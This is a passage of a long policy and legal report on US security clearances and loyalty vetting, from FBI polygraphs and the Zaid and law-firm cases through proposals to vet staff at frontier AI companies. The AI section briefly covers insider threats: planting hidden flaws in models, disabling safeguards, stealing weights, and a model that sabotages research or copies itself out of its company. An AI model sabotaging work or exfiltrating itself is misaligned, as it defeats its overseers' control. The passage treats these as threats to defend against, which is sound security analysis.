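The same article described the FBI using polygraphs to find whoever had told reporters that Patel wanted a service weapon, although he was not an agent. Looking for leakers is an ordinary use of the polygraph, even if this leak was more embarrassing than dangerous. But complaining about the boss is common in most workplaces and reveals no secrets. If the report is accurate, the bureau was using a security test to find out who disliked its director, and because FBI staff cannot work without a clearance, an admission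 can end a career.

### Political posts, career posts and a category in between

Presidents have good reason to care whether officials will carry out their program. Voters expect the government to do roughly what the president they elected promised, and elections would change very little if civil servants could quietly stall every policy they disliked. Trump and his supporters say career staff did this in his first term, and some probably did. Taylor had boasted of resistance inside the administration, though he was a political appointee himself.

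American practice divides government jobs into two kinds. A president fills about 4,000 posts with political appointees, who usually leave when he does. He can ask a prospective deputy secretary whether she supports his program and reject her if she doesn't. Career staff are supposed to serve presidents of either party, so the test for them is whether they will carry out lawful instructions, even from a president they voted against.

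The Supreme Court has given this division some constitutional force. In *Elrod v. Burns* (1976), it ruled for employees of an Illinois sheriff's office who had lost or stood to lose their jobs because they were not Democrats. Under *Branti v. Finkel* (1980), a government must show that party affiliation is an appropriate requirement for doing the job well. *Rutan v. Republican Party of Illinois* (1990) extended the rule to hiring, promotion and transfers, over a dissent by Justice Antonin Scalia, who argued that patronage had a long history and helped keep political parties strong. For most public jobs, these rulings rejected the appeals court's view in Dorothy Bailey's case that the Constitution let a president discriminate for political reasons. The unions relied on all three rulings in challenging the essay question, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *American Federation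 of Government Employees, AFL-CIO v. Kupor*.

Intelligence and law enforcement officials need more independence from the president than most. An analyst may have to tell him that his policy is failing, and an FBI agent may have to investigate his friends. The heads of these agencies are still political appointees, and some of the people the *Washington Post* described were candidates for top posts, where questions about the president's agenda are normal. That makes it less objectionable that interviewers asked them about politics, but it does not excuse rejecting them for a correct answer about an election.

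The administration has also tried to weaken the job protections that separate career posts from political ones. On his first day back in office, Trump revived Schedule F, a plan from the end of his first term that is now called Schedule Policy/Career. It creates a category for career employees whose work influences policy and makes them much easier to dismiss. They lose the usual notice and the right to appeal a dismissal to the Merit Systems Protection Board. OPM estimated that the category would cover about 50,000 jobs, which is 2 percent of the federal workforce and more than twelve times the number of political appointees.

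OPM issued the final rule in February 2026, and it took effect on March 9. A post changes category only when the president orders it, so the rule itself did not reclassify anyone. Unions and advocacy groups had first sued over the plan in January 2025, arguing that Congress had given these employees protections that a president could not remove by reclassifying their jobs. OPM replied that the law already exempts policy-making posts from those protections and lets the president decide which posts those are.

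Trump's order states that employees in the category are "not required to personally or politically support the current President" or his policies, so on paper it is not a loyalty test. They must carry those policies out "to the best of their ability", and failing to do so is grounds for dismissal. That is close to the ordinary duty of a civil servant, but it is hard to tell who has failed. Suppose an economist warns that a new tariff will raise prices, and her manager, who wants the tariff, decides she is obstructing it. Under the old rules she could make the agency prove its case to an outside board. The agency now decides for itself, so she may conclude that it is safer to keep the warning to herself.

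### The ban on transgender troops

Trump's order of January 27, 2025, on transgender people in the armed forces excluded a group regardless of its members' opinions of him. The Pentagon's policy, issued a month later, disqualified anyone with a current diagnosis, a history, or symptoms of gender dysphoria, which is distress at a mismatch between a person's sex and gender identity. The policy allowed narrow exceptions, but not for anyone who had tried to transition. A defense official said about 4,200 of some two million troops had the diagnosis.

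The order cited both readiness and character. Medical treatment can keep soldiers from deploying, and the military may reject people with many conditions for that reason. On character, Trump wrote that living as a gender other than one's sex conflicts with a soldier's commitment to an "honorable, truthful, and disciplined lifestyle". Every vetting system tries to assess honesty, normally by looking for lies, but the order treated a whole group as dishonest by definition, so a spotless record could not help. Commander Emily Shilling, the lead plaintiff in one of the lawsuits, was a Navy pilot who had flown more than sixty combat missions.

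Two federal judges blocked the policy in March 2025. In Washington, D.C., Judge Ana Reyes called it "soaked in animus and dripping with pretext" and found that its conclusions had no basis in fact. Judge Benjamin Settle ruled for Shilling and others in Washington State. On May 6 the Supreme Court suspended Settle's order without giving reasons, over the objection of three justices. The Pentagon then began removing people. In December 2025 a divided appeals court also suspended Reyes's order while the government appealed. The majority thought she had given too little weight to the military's judgment, but the dissenting judge thought the government had not produced evidence of any such judgment.

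In these orders, the courts allowed the policy to operate during the lawsuits, largely because judges rarely overrule the armed forces on who is fit to serve. The courts did not decide that transgender troops were a danger to anyone. The case for the ban would be stronger if the Pentagon had compared how often transgender troops and troops with other treatable conditions could deploy, and then applied one standard to all of them. Under the ban, a soldier who meets every physical requirement still has to leave, as gay sailors did under the policy the Crittenden board reviewed.

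### Nineteen intelligence officers

The CIA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence singled out a much smaller group, officers assigned to work on diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) programs. On January 20, 2025, Trump ordered agencies to end their DEI work, which included recruiting from a wider range of backgrounds and making offices accessible to disabled staff. Within days the two agencies put these officers on leave, and then moved to dismiss them. Nineteen eventually joined a lawsuit. Most were career intelligence officers on temporary assignments, and the agencies had not accused them of misconduct or poor work.

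Trump had the power to close the programs and had campaigned on doing so. That would explain reassigning the officers, but not dismissing them. The government relied on a law that lets the CIA director dismiss anyone when he considers it "necessary or advisable in the interests of the United States". The phrase covers almost any reason. Congress made it that broad because an intelligence agency sometimes has to remove people without explaining why, but in this case the reason was already public.

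In March 2025 Judge Anthony Trenga ordered the agencies to let the officers appeal and to consider them for other posts. In July 2026 a panel of the Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Virginia, voted 2–1 to uphold the order to allow appeals, according to Law360's *4th Circ. Says Fired CIA Officers Must Be Allowed To Appeal*. By August the government had asked the full court to rehear the case, as Law360's *Feds Seek Full 4th Circ. Review Of DEI Firings Row* reports. The panel's ruling entitles the officers to an appeal but does not give them their jobs back, and they could still lose the appeal.

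The dismissals also fit badly with the argument that officials should carry out an elected president's program, because these officers had been carrying out the previous president's. Joe Biden had told agencies to expand this work, and the officers' superiors had assigned them to it. If a new president can dismiss people for following the last one's lawful instructions, a prudent officer will try to avoid any assignment the other party dislikes, including those from the current president.

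## How far courts will review a clearance decision, 1955 to 2026

A court has agreed that the intelligence officers who lost their jobs over DEI work should get an appeal inside their agencies. People who lose a clearance have a harder time, because judges have mostly refused to consider whether a clearance decision was right. The Supreme Court has never decided whether the Constitution limits a president's reasons for revoking a clearance. It came close to deciding related questions three times in the 1950s, but ruled on narrower grounds each time.

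### Three narrow wins

John Peters, a professor of medicine at Yale, advised the Public Health Service a few days a year, work that gave him no access to secrets. His agency's loyalty board cleared him twice, the second time after a full hearing. In 1953 the Loyalty Review Board reopened his case, found a reasonable doubt about his loyalty based on informants he could not identify, and barred him from federal service for three years. Peters wanted the Supreme Court to rule that the government could not bar him on the evidence of secret accusers. In *Peters v. Hobby* (1955), Chief Justice Earl Warren avoided that question by holding that the Review Board had no authority to reopen the case. Truman's order let it hear appeals only from decisions against employees, and Peters had won. The Court ordered the finding removed from his record but could not reinstate him, because his appointment had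 expired.

The government suspended Kendrick Cole, a Food and Drug Administration inspector in New York, over his alleged communist friends and his part in the Nature Friends of America, a group on the Attorney General's list. Cole replied that his associations were his own business, and the government fired him under Eisenhower's order. As a veteran he could normally have appealed to the Civil Service Commission, but the order relied on a 1950 statute that allowed summary dismissals in the interest of national security. In *Cole v. Young* (1956), Justice John Marshall Harlan concluded that Congress had meant the statute to cover only jobs that directly affected the nation's safety, and nobody had determined that Cole's was one of them. Tom Clark, who had been responsible for the list as Attorney General, complained in dissent that the Court had taken away the government's best weapon against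 subversion.

William Greene, an aeronautical engineer, managed a company that made equipment for the armed forces. In 1953 the Navy withdrew his clearance, mostly because of his contacts with Soviet diplomats, which he said were about business, and with people he had met through his former wife. The company could not keep a manager who was barred from seeing its work, and Greene became a draftsman at about a quarter of his old salary. The boards that heard his case relied on reports from people he could not question. In *Greene v. McElroy* (1959), Chief Justice Warren wrote that the government needed explicit authority to destroy a man's career on such evidence, and that neither Congress nor the president had given the Defense Department that authority.

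All three men won because officials had exceeded their delegated authority. Congress or the president could therefore have overcome each ruling by granting more. After Greene's case, Eisenhower instead mostly limited officials' power. Executive Order 10865 of February 1960 gave contractors' employees written reasons, a chance to appear in person and, with exceptions, the right to cross-examine witnesses against them.

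### Thomas Egan and the review board

Thomas Egan was a laborer at a submarine repair base in Washington State, a job that required a clearance. The Navy refused him one because of his criminal record, which included assault and illegal possession of a gun. It gave him its reasons and a chance to reply, and then dismissed him. Egan appealed to the Merit Systems Protection Board, wanting it to decide whether the Navy had been right to refuse the clearance, because the refusal was the Navy's only ground for dismissing him.

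In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court held by five votes to three that a civil service statute did not let the board review the substance of a clearance decision. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025), which Judge Amir Ali wrote in Mark Zaid's case, emphasizes how little *Egan* decided. Justice Harry Blackmun had called the question "narrow". He assumed that the board could still check whether Egan's job required a clearance, whether the Navy had refused him one, and whether it had followed the proper procedures. Egan had not made a constitutional claim, and his case did not concern what a court could do.

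Blackmun wrote that the Constitution gives the president authority over secrets as Commander in Chief, and that this authority does not depend on Congress. He also described a clearance decision as a prediction about how someone might behave under pressure, and thought it "not reasonably possible for an outside nonexpert body" to second-guess one. Judges are also outsiders without training in security work, so his reasoning seemed to apply to courts, although the holding did not.

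Lower courts soon applied *Egan*'s bar on reviewing clearance decisions to themselves. In *Ryan v. Reno* (1999), the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court that hears many of these disputes, refused to consider discrimination claims that depended on a clearance decision. It said the bar covered any nonexpert body, "whether administrative or judicial". It later extended the bar to claims under the Administrative Procedure Act and to an employee who had lost his certification to work around nuclear materials. *Norton v. Macy* had required agencies to show how an employee's private life affected the work before they dismissed him, but after *Egan*, an agency that refused a clearance seldom had to show such a connection to anyone outside the agency.

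Other appeals courts have mostly agreed, though they describe the bar on review differently. Bloomberg Law's *Former DHS Worker's Appeal of Security Clearance Review Denied* (2026) reports that the Seventh Circuit called the bar a "nonjurisdictional limit". A former Homeland Security employee had claimed that his clearance stalled because he had complained of disability discrimination. The judges thought the lower court had the power to hear his suit but could not review the clearance decision, so he lost.

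### The CIA technician's claim

Less than four months after *Egan*, the Supreme Court decided *Webster v. Doe*. A CIA technician had voluntarily told a security officer that he was gay, and had passed a polygraph test on whether he had given away secrets. The CIA dismissed him under the statute that the government later used against the DEI officers. Chief Justice William Rehnquist accepted that no court could judge whether a dismissal met the statute's loose standard. But he held that the technician could still argue in court that his dismissal violated the Constitution, because Congress had not clearly barred such claims and barring them would have raised a "serious constitutional question".

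*Webster* and *Egan* are awkward to apply together. If the CIA dismisses a man for being gay, he can bring a constitutional claim. If it first revokes his clearance for being gay and then dismisses him for having no clearance, *Egan* may prevent a court from hearing that claim. Katsas (2024), in *Jason Lee v. Merrick Garland*, reconciled the decisions by saying that *Webster* concerned only a power to dismiss people that Congress had given the director, while *Egan* concerned a power that the Constitution gives the president. The distinction is coherent, but it lets an agency choose the procedure that courts will not review.

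### The merits and the method

The D.C. Circuit still allows one kind of challenge to a clearance decision. Judges may not review the merits of the decision, but they may sometimes review the method used to reach it.

The distinction comes from *National Federation of Federal Employees v. Greenberg* (1993). Defense Department employees objected to questions on a clearance form about illegal drugs and mental health, which they thought violated their privacy and their right not to incriminate themselves. They already held clearances and did not ask the court to grant or restore any. Judge Raymond Randolph wrote that even if the president alone decides who sees secrets, judges may "properly scrutinize the manner" in which he goes about it. Nobody, he pointed out, would let the government search employees' homes at random and without warrants to gather information for their clearances. The court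 held that it could review the employees' claims, but rejected them because it found the questions constitutional.

In *Rattigan v. Holder* (2012), an FBI agent said that colleagues had retaliated against him for complaining of discrimination by reporting him to the bureau's Security Division, which then investigated his clearance. The court held that *Egan* protected the judgments of the division's trained staff, but not necessarily those of everyone who reported to them. To avoid discouraging honest reports, it allowed a claim only if colleagues had reported information they knew was false. Rattigan could not prove this, and he finally lost in 2015.

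Jason Lee's case set the opposite limit. Lee, an American of Chinese ancestry, joined the FBI in 2003 and held a Top Secret clearance. He failed polygraph tests in 2013 and 2014, and the bureau revoked his clearance. He appealed within the Justice Department, which ordered a third test in 2018. Before it began, Lee admitted that he had been a source for articles criticizing the FBI's polygraph practices. The test ended when he refused to say more about what he had told reporters. The department upheld the revocation, citing his apparent deception, his refusal to answer and the rule that any doubt counts against the employee. The FBI then dismissed him.

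Lee claimed that the real reasons were his race, his national origin and his contacts with the press. Because the case was at an early stage, the court had to assume that the facts he alleged were true, and it still ruled against him. Katsas wrote that whether to revoke a clearance is a political question, one that the Constitution leaves to the elected branches, and that judges have no workable standard for deciding how much risk is too much or whether someone has "sound judgment". He left room for Congress to restrict the president's discretion by statute. He also left *Greenberg* in place, because the employees in that case had not tried to reverse a clearance decision.

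### What the judge found in Zaid's case

Mark Zaid sued in May 2025, seven months after the ruling against Lee. Because he wanted his clearance back, it was hard for him to show that he was challenging the method used to revoke it.

Zaid had held a clearance for more than twenty years. In 2019 he represented the intelligence officer whose complaint about Trump's dealings with Ukraine led to the first impeachment. Trump showed Zaid's photograph at a rally, called him a "sleazeball" and later said Zaid should be sued, "maybe for treason". In February 2025 Zaid sued the government on behalf of FBI employees who had investigated the January 6 attack and feared reprisals. Four days later a news outlet reported that Trump was planning to revoke Zaid's clearance. Gabbard announced the revocation on social media in March, and Trump's memorandum naming fifteen people followed. The agencies then wrote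 to Zaid that he no longer had access. He could not even read a classified complaint he had filed for a client. In an interview Gabbard mentioned Zaid by name and agreed that the recent revocations had been "fun".

On December 23, 2025, Ali made a preliminary finding, before any trial, that Zaid's work for whistleblowers and other opponents of the government was the "sole reason" for the revocation. The government's lawyers admitted that the agencies had revoked the clearance without any of the usual process, and offered no other reason specific to Zaid.

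That admission was also why Ali thought he could hear the case. *Egan* and *Lee* protect an official's prediction about a particular person from review, and nobody had made one about Zaid. Trump's memorandum cited only the "national interest", which could mean almost anything, and did not mention national security. Ali concluded that he was being asked whether the government could legally skip the assessment it gives everyone else, which he considered an ordinary legal question.

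He then found that Zaid would probably win on three claims:

1. Free speech. The First Amendment protects a lawyer's petitions on behalf of clients, and the government may not punish him for them.
2. Due process. Nobody has a property right in a clearance. But the Constitution requires a fair procedure when the government both shuts a person out of his profession and publicly damages his name. Gabbard's office had said that the people on the list "abused public trust for political purposes".
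3. Right to counsel. Zaid's clients could no longer use the lawyer they had chosen, and the government had no legitimate reason for preventing them.

The second claim shows how far the law has moved since 1950, when Judge Prettyman held that due process did not protect Dorothy Bailey's job. The claim also depends on publicity. An agency that revokes a clearance quietly does not damage the holder's reputation, so the holder has a weaker claim than Zaid did.

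Ali allowed three more claims to continue without deciding whether Zaid would probably win them. One was that the memorandum amounted to a bill of attainder, which punishes named people without trial, as Congress had done in the *Lovett* case. The government replied that the Constitution forbids only legislatures from doing this. Ali found it hard to imagine that the framers had meant to let the president do it, and quoted Justice Hugo Black, who had written the same in a 1951 case about the Attorney General's list.

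From January 13, 2026, the order barred the agencies from applying Trump's memorandum to Zaid, but it did not protect the other people on the list. The agencies could still revoke his clearance for other reasons if they used their ordinary procedures.

### The four law firms

Four other judges in the same courthouse had already ruled on Trump's orders against law firms. Two of them, John Bates and Richard Leon, were Republican appointees. All four decided that they could review the suspension of the firms' clearances, though their reasons differed somewhat.

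| Firm | Judge and date | Why the judge could review the suspensions |
|---|---|---|
| Perkins Coie | Beryl Howell, May 2, 2025 | They were a general policy toward one firm, not a decision by expert examiners about an individual |
| Jenner & Block | John Bates, May 23, 2025 | A blanket suspension involves no prediction about any particular person |
| WilmerHale | Richard Leon, May 27, 2025 | The firm was challenging the lack of process |
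| Susman Godfrey | Loren AliKhan, June 27, 2025 | They were a blanket policy, unconnected with national security |

The judges also agreed that the motive was retaliation. Howell called it "the only plausible motive" for the review of Perkins Coie's clearances, and Bates had "no doubt" that Trump was retaliating against Jenner. Leon's opinion for the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2025) struck down the whole order against WilmerHale.

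The firms won broader relief than Zaid did. The judges permanently blocked the orders, including the parts about government contracts and access to federal buildings. They reversed the clearance suspensions, and in three of the four cases they also told the government to stop the reviews Trump had ordered.

On March 2, 2026, the government told the D.C. Circuit that it would drop its appeals in the law-firm cases, but then changed its mind, according to the Washington Examiner's *Court allows DOJ to proceed with appeal over law firm executive orders*. The court let the appeals proceed and heard the firms' cases together with Zaid's.

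### The government's argument

The government's lawyers relied above all on Jason Lee's case. Like Zaid, Lee said that he had lost his clearance because of protected speech and that the official reasons were a pretext. The D.C. Circuit refused to consider whether this was true. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Brief for Appellants* (2026) argues, in effect, that the law firms' claims should fail too. If judges cannot ask whether an FBI official revoked one man's clearance out of spite, they can hardly ask the same about the president, who has more authority over secrets than any official. On this argument, it should not matter that he suspended a whole firm's clearances at once, because he still weighed the risk of letting those lawyers see classified information while the government looked into it.

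The government then argued in its brief that if the judges had objected only to its method, they could have told it to assess each lawyer individually and decide again. Instead they restored the clearances, and three of them stopped the reviews in which those assessments could have taken place. The government also argued that nobody can find that a suspension was "retaliation" without examining the reasons for it, which *Egan* forbids. It warned that a good lawyer can describe almost any bad decision as the product of a bad procedure, so shielding only the merits from review would protect very little.

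In Zaid's case the government also argued that presidential orders on clearance procedure bind the agencies but not the president. In its February brief, it called Ali's ruling an "extraordinary order" (quoted in Washington Examiner, *Judge overstepped by ordering Mark Zaid’s security clearance restored*, 2026).

The argument about remedies is strong against the judges who stopped the reviews. It is weaker against Ali, who canceled a decision that the agencies had reached without any procedure and left them free to start again with proper procedures. The order for the DEI officers was even more cautious, since it gave them an appeal but not their jobs.

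The claim that process is also beyond review has a weaker basis. In *Egan*, the Supreme Court assumed that the review board could check whether an employee had received the required procedures. The government had told the Court, in a brief that Ali quotes, that the board could reject a clearance decision if the agency had not given the employee notice, reasons and a chance to respond. Zaid received none of these before he lost his clearance.

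### Race, religion and a bribe

The appeals court heard both disputes on May 14, 2026. The panel consisted of two Obama appointees, Sri Srinivasan and Cornelia Pillard, and one Trump appointee, Neomi Rao. The judges had set aside forty minutes for the hearing, but it lasted about two hours.

The judges wanted to know whether the government's argument had any limit. Ali had raised the same question eleven months earlier, when he asked about a president who revoked lawyers' clearances because they were Catholic, according to Law360's *ZAID v. EXECUTIVE OFFICE OF THE PRESIDENT et al*. This time the government's lawyer, Abhishek Kambli, said that courts could not review a revocation even if the president's reason was the holder's race, religion or refusal to pay him a $1 million bribe, according to Foretek (2026), *DOJ Asserts Broad Power In BigLaw Executive Order Appeal*. Morgan (2026), in *Perkins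 Coie v. DOJ Oral Argument*, confirms that the government "never wavered" on this. He is not neutral, since his organization, the Washington Legal Foundation, had filed a brief for the firms, but it also generally favors strong presidential power.

Kambli was addressing who could stop a president from selling clearances, and was not saying that selling them is lawful. On the government's view, only Congress or the voters could stop it. That position is consistent, and some constitutional questions are left to Congress and the voters, but it is poorly suited to secret decisions about individuals. Voters are unlikely to hear that an analyst has lost her clearance because of her religion, and if they do, she may be unable to tell them much about her work.

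The judges also asked why Trump's orders spoke of the national interest instead of national security, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s Law Firm Targeting Over Security Queried by Judges* (2026). Paul Clement, who argued for the firms, said the government relied so heavily on the limits of judicial power because it could not defend what the orders did. He also said the orders left other lawyers unable to sue the Trump administration without risking their clearances.

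### Where the line could give way

Rao found the weak point in Zaid's argument when she asked his lawyer, Abbe Lowell, what would happen if a president canceled the existing orders on clearance procedure and then made a decision about one person. Lowell conceded that this would be an individual determination but insisted that a court could still review how the president had made it. Rao replied that, as she read the precedents, courts could not review the substance of a revocation. Law & Crime's *'A blank check for forbidden government retaliation'* reports the exchange at length.

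Her example is troubling because it would be so easy to carry out. Trump's memorandum was open to challenge because it named people in a batch, gave no reasons specific to any of them and left out the words "national security". A more careful White House could write a paragraph on each person, mention classified information and have an agency hold a short hearing. The motive might be the same, but the case would look much more like Lee's than Zaid's. Nora, the invented analyst who lost her clearance over an unreported lodger after she criticized a program to Congress, would probably lose in court, because her agency followed every step.

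The distinction therefore helps courts catch careless abuse more than careful abuse. This still has some value, because an agency that has to write down its reasons and hear a reply may find that it has no case, and a hearing creates witnesses and documents that may later embarrass the agency. But the official who ordered the inquiry can also use the time this takes to look for a better pretext.

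Zaid's free speech claim is more vulnerable than his due process claim. A judge can decide whether he received notice and a hearing by looking only at what the agencies did. But deciding whether Trump was punishing him for his clients requires asking why Trump acted, which is close to the question that courts cannot review under *Lee*. Ali reasoned that nobody had made a security judgment, so he had none to second-guess. That reasoning works when the government admits that it skipped the assessment. If the government says it made one, a judge would have to decide whether it was being honest, and it is not clear that she could do so without reviewing the merits of the assessment.

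A court could instead distinguish between general policies and individual decisions. In 2017 Judge David Tatel of the D.C. Circuit wrote in a separate opinion that an employee could challenge a policy of treating Muslims or naturalized citizens differently, because such a claim would be like those in *Greenberg*. That approach would cover Kambli's examples of race and religion when the government applies a rule to a whole group, but it would not help one person whom a president dislikes.

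People who get a court to hear their case can still lose. The court in *Greenberg* ruled against the employees. In September 2026 a divided D.C. Circuit panel found that the Pentagon was justified in citing national security to exclude the AI company Anthropic's models from its supply chain, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD*.

Lawyers who followed the May argument expected the firms to win on most points. James Pearce of the Washington Litigation Group thought the government's best hopes were a dissent from Rao or a ruling that revived only the clearance provisions, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Makes Little Headway in Push to Revive Trump Law Firm Orders* (2026). Such a split ruling would suit the firms well enough, but Zaid's case is entirely about his clearance.

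The same article expected a decision within weeks. In late June the Knight Institute's *Zaid v. Executive Office of the President* (2026), a page from a free speech group that supports Zaid, still listed his case as undecided, and there was no sign of a ruling by early December. Zaid has his clearance in the meantime. But when the government agreed in January to obey Ali's order, it left open whether the intelligence agencies would try to revoke the clearance again for new reasons. If they do, Zaid should get written reasons and a hearing, but the deciding official will need only a doubt to revoke the clearance.

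## Vetting of people and companies that build frontier AI, 2024 to 2026

Most secrets at frontier AI companies, which develop the most capable AI models, fall outside the clearance system. The models are private property and not classified information, so an engineer can usually work on them without a government background check. Since 2024 security researchers have argued that this should change, but most of their plans for vetting AI staff are still proposals. In 2026 the government offered companies help with vetting, imposed export controls that lasted eighteen days, and excluded one American company from military supply chains as a security risk.

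### What there is to steal or sabotage

The most obvious target is the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the nonprofit research organization RAND, cites an estimate that GPT-4 cost $78 million to train. Someone who copied the weights could run such a model for less than half a cent per roughly 750 words, without the developer's restrictions or monitoring.

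Training techniques are much easier to steal than model weights, which take up terabytes and are awkward to smuggle out. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a later RAND report, points out that a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can reveal a technique. Unreleased models also need protection because they are typically more capable than the public versions and have fewer safeguards.

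An insider could also do damage without stealing anything, by disabling a model's safeguards or corrupting its training data. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* describes how a foreign government could plant a hidden flaw in peacetime and exploit it in a war. The flaw would not hurt the company's profits in the meantime, so the company has less reason than the country to look for it.

Nevo's list of ways to reach an insider includes bribery, extortion and getting a spy hired. Experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted rated such methods highly feasible for every class of attacker, from amateurs to the most capable states. These ratings are informed opinion rather than a count of cases, but the methods are old, and a single physicist at Los Alamos, Klaus Fuchs, gave the Soviet Union detailed information about the design of the atomic bomb.

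Vetting does not prevent theft that can be done without a spy inside the company. In April 2026 the White House complained that Chinese laboratories had sent millions of queries to American models to replicate their abilities, according to The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster*.

### From RAND's security levels to the SL5 Standard

RAND's 2024 report sorted defenses into five levels according to the attackers they could stop. Its demands on staff and owners rise with the level:

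- Level 3, against criminal gangs and disgruntled employees, requires a program to detect insider threats.
- Level 4, against most state-sponsored hackers, adds occasional tests of employees' integrity and vetting of investors and others with influence over the company.
- Level 5, against the top-priority operations of the most capable states, calls for protection equivalent to that of the government's most restricted Top Secret material.

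RAND concluded that level 5 was not yet possible and would probably require help from the national security agencies. Some of the experts it interviewed wanted to cut the number of people with access to the weights to the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary or unworkable. The number affects how much vetting a company needs, since it can investigate twenty people far more thoroughly than two thousand.

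Nevo, who co-wrote the report, later proposed that CISA and DCSA, the agency that investigates people for clearances, design a screening process for AI staff. He thought the process might need exceptions to employment law and cited nuclear regulation as a precedent for them.

The most detailed rules so far come from the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit group that wants companies to be able to reach level 5 by 2028 or 2029. Its first draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), is dated March 2026 and was released more widely in May. The draft assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. Senior security officers at Anthropic and OpenAI contributed, though according to the draft, contributors do not necessarily endorse all of it. No company has to follow it. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, from the Institute for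 Security and Technology, acknowledges that the best current practice falls short of level 5 and predicts that, on the present course, AI will be automating AI research before anyone reaches that level.

The draft requires a company to assign every job one of five sensitivity levels, based on how close the job brings someone to the protected models and the systems that guard them.

| Sensitivity level | Checks | Main obligations |
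|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary corporate access) | Background questionnaire and baseline checks, repeated every 18 months | Confidentiality agreement, consent to monitoring |
| 2 | Somewhat deeper and more frequent | The same |
| 3 | Deeper again | Reporting foreign contacts, limits on second jobs |
| 4 | Interviews with the employee and references | Approval by two people for critical operations, notice of travel |
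| 5 (custodians of the weights) | Interviews, with rescreening every 13 months | Special handling rules, restrictions after leaving |

The draft requires everyone to fill in a "Private SF-86", modeled on the government's long clearance questionnaire. That is a lot to ask of employees who don't work with models, such as payroll clerks. It also creates a file of debts, relatives and past troubles that would be valuable to a spy. RAND's examples of successful hacking include the breach of the Office of Personnel Management, in which hackers stole background-investigation files.

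People are also rescreened when they move to a more sensitive job or when monitoring finds something worrying. The longest interval, 18 months, is much shorter than the several years that used to pass between government reinvestigations.

The draft combines vetting with two-person rules. Only people at level 5 may enter the most secure rooms without an escort, and two authorized people must be there at all times. Operations on the weights also need two people's approval. If both rules work, a spy who passes every check still needs an accomplice. According to the draft, these rules are especially important because a private company's vetting has limits against a sophisticated adversary.

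The draft reproduces federal guidance that "ongoing patterns of disgruntled behavior" and conflicts with colleagues often precede insider crimes. That may well be true, but an honest researcher who argues for weeks that a model is unsafe to release could look disgruntled to a manager who wants to release it. Oppenheimer's opponents treated his lack of enthusiasm for the hydrogen bomb in much the same way. A company would need to distinguish objecting to a decision from planning to sabotage it.

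### Private vetting or government vetting

Thiergart and colleagues call their scheme the strongest feasible private approximation of government clearances, but leave open whether it is strong enough. A company may use only sources that a private employer can lawfully consult, so it can phone an applicant's former manager but cannot look up whether the applicant's business partner works for a foreign intelligence service.

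The draft lists three ways to involve the government: classified contracts, information-sharing arrangements, and new legislation. Other proposals also point toward more official involvement. *AI Security Priorities*, a July 2026 research agenda, recommends that agencies formally sponsor AI staff for clearances and that companies employ security officers who know the clearance rules. It cites Section 1627 of the fiscal 2026 defense authorization act, on security requirements for AI procurement, as an example of how Congress could set insider-threat rules for the Pentagon's AI contractors. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think that protecting training techniques against the most capable states would take "government-standard personnel vetting".

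Researchers would face different risks under government clearances and private vetting. If their jobs came to depend on clearances, they would have written criteria and, at least formally, a right to appeal. But a president could suspend their clearances, as Trump did to staff at the cybersecurity company that employed Chris Krebs, and courts would probably not review whether the suspension was justified. Under private vetting, the president would have no clearance to revoke, but the company would decide, and the constitutional limits on government decisions do not generally bind private employers. A company could use a background check as a pretext to remove an internal critic, just as an agency could.

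Employee vetting does not cover the AI itself. The draft treats a model that sabotages research or copies itself out of the company as another kind of insider, but leaves specific defenses against such a model to later versions of the document.

### What the June 2026 memorandum says

On June 5, 2026, Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026), a directive on AI for the military and intelligence agencies. It gives the secretaries of war and energy, the head of the NSA and the Director of National Intelligence 120 days to develop partnerships with "willing private-sector companies" to protect the most advanced AI. The partnerships "may include", among other things, sharing intelligence about threats, testing defenses together and "assisting with personnel vetting".

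That phrase is the whole policy on vetting AI companies' staff. The memorandum does not specify which employees the government would help vet, what criteria it would use, who would decide or whether an employee could appeal. It does not require any company to accept help.

The 120 days ended on October 3. The government does not appear to have announced a vetting partnership with any AI company since then, although it could have arranged one privately. Formally, at least, the memorandum offered help, and a system for vetting AI staff is still a proposal.

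The offer of vetting may also become harder to refuse, if companies that want Pentagon or intelligence work are informally expected to accept it. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, raises the same concern about another part of the memorandum, which creates a reserve of outside AI experts to help the government.

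The memorandum sets much stricter rules for suppliers. Agencies must ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can block, disable, degrade or materially modify an AI system the military depends on without the government's knowledge and approval. They must also end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the memorandum's policies. This requirement also covers subcontractors. If national security requires it, an agency can keep using such a company under a waiver of up to a year, which it must report to the White House within 30 days.

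An army has good reason to avoid suppliers that can switch off their software during a battle. But "a pattern of conduct" is vague, and the policies it refers to include a ban on using AI to "embed ideological bias", a phrase the memorandum does not define. Crowell & Moring reads the clause as aimed at companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. The text does not mention such limits directly, so the clause's effect on these companies depends largely on whether officials count a contract restriction, or a model's own refusal, as a way to "prevent use".

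### The export controls on two Claude models

On June 12, a week after the memorandum, the Commerce Department's export control bureau told Anthropic that the company needed a license to release two of its models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, to any foreign person anywhere. This showed how quickly the government could shut foreign employees out of frontier AI. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* recounts what followed.

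The order also applied inside the United States. Under a long-standing rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner there counts as an export to that person's country. If a Canadian researcher opened a controlled model at her desk in San Francisco, that would count as an export to Canada, and her employer would need a license.

Anthropic had no way to screen its users by nationality, so it suspended access to both models worldwide. Its foreign employees lost access too. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on June 30, after two weeks of negotiations, and Anthropic began restoring access. The settlement covered only those two models, so the department could issue a similar order for another model.

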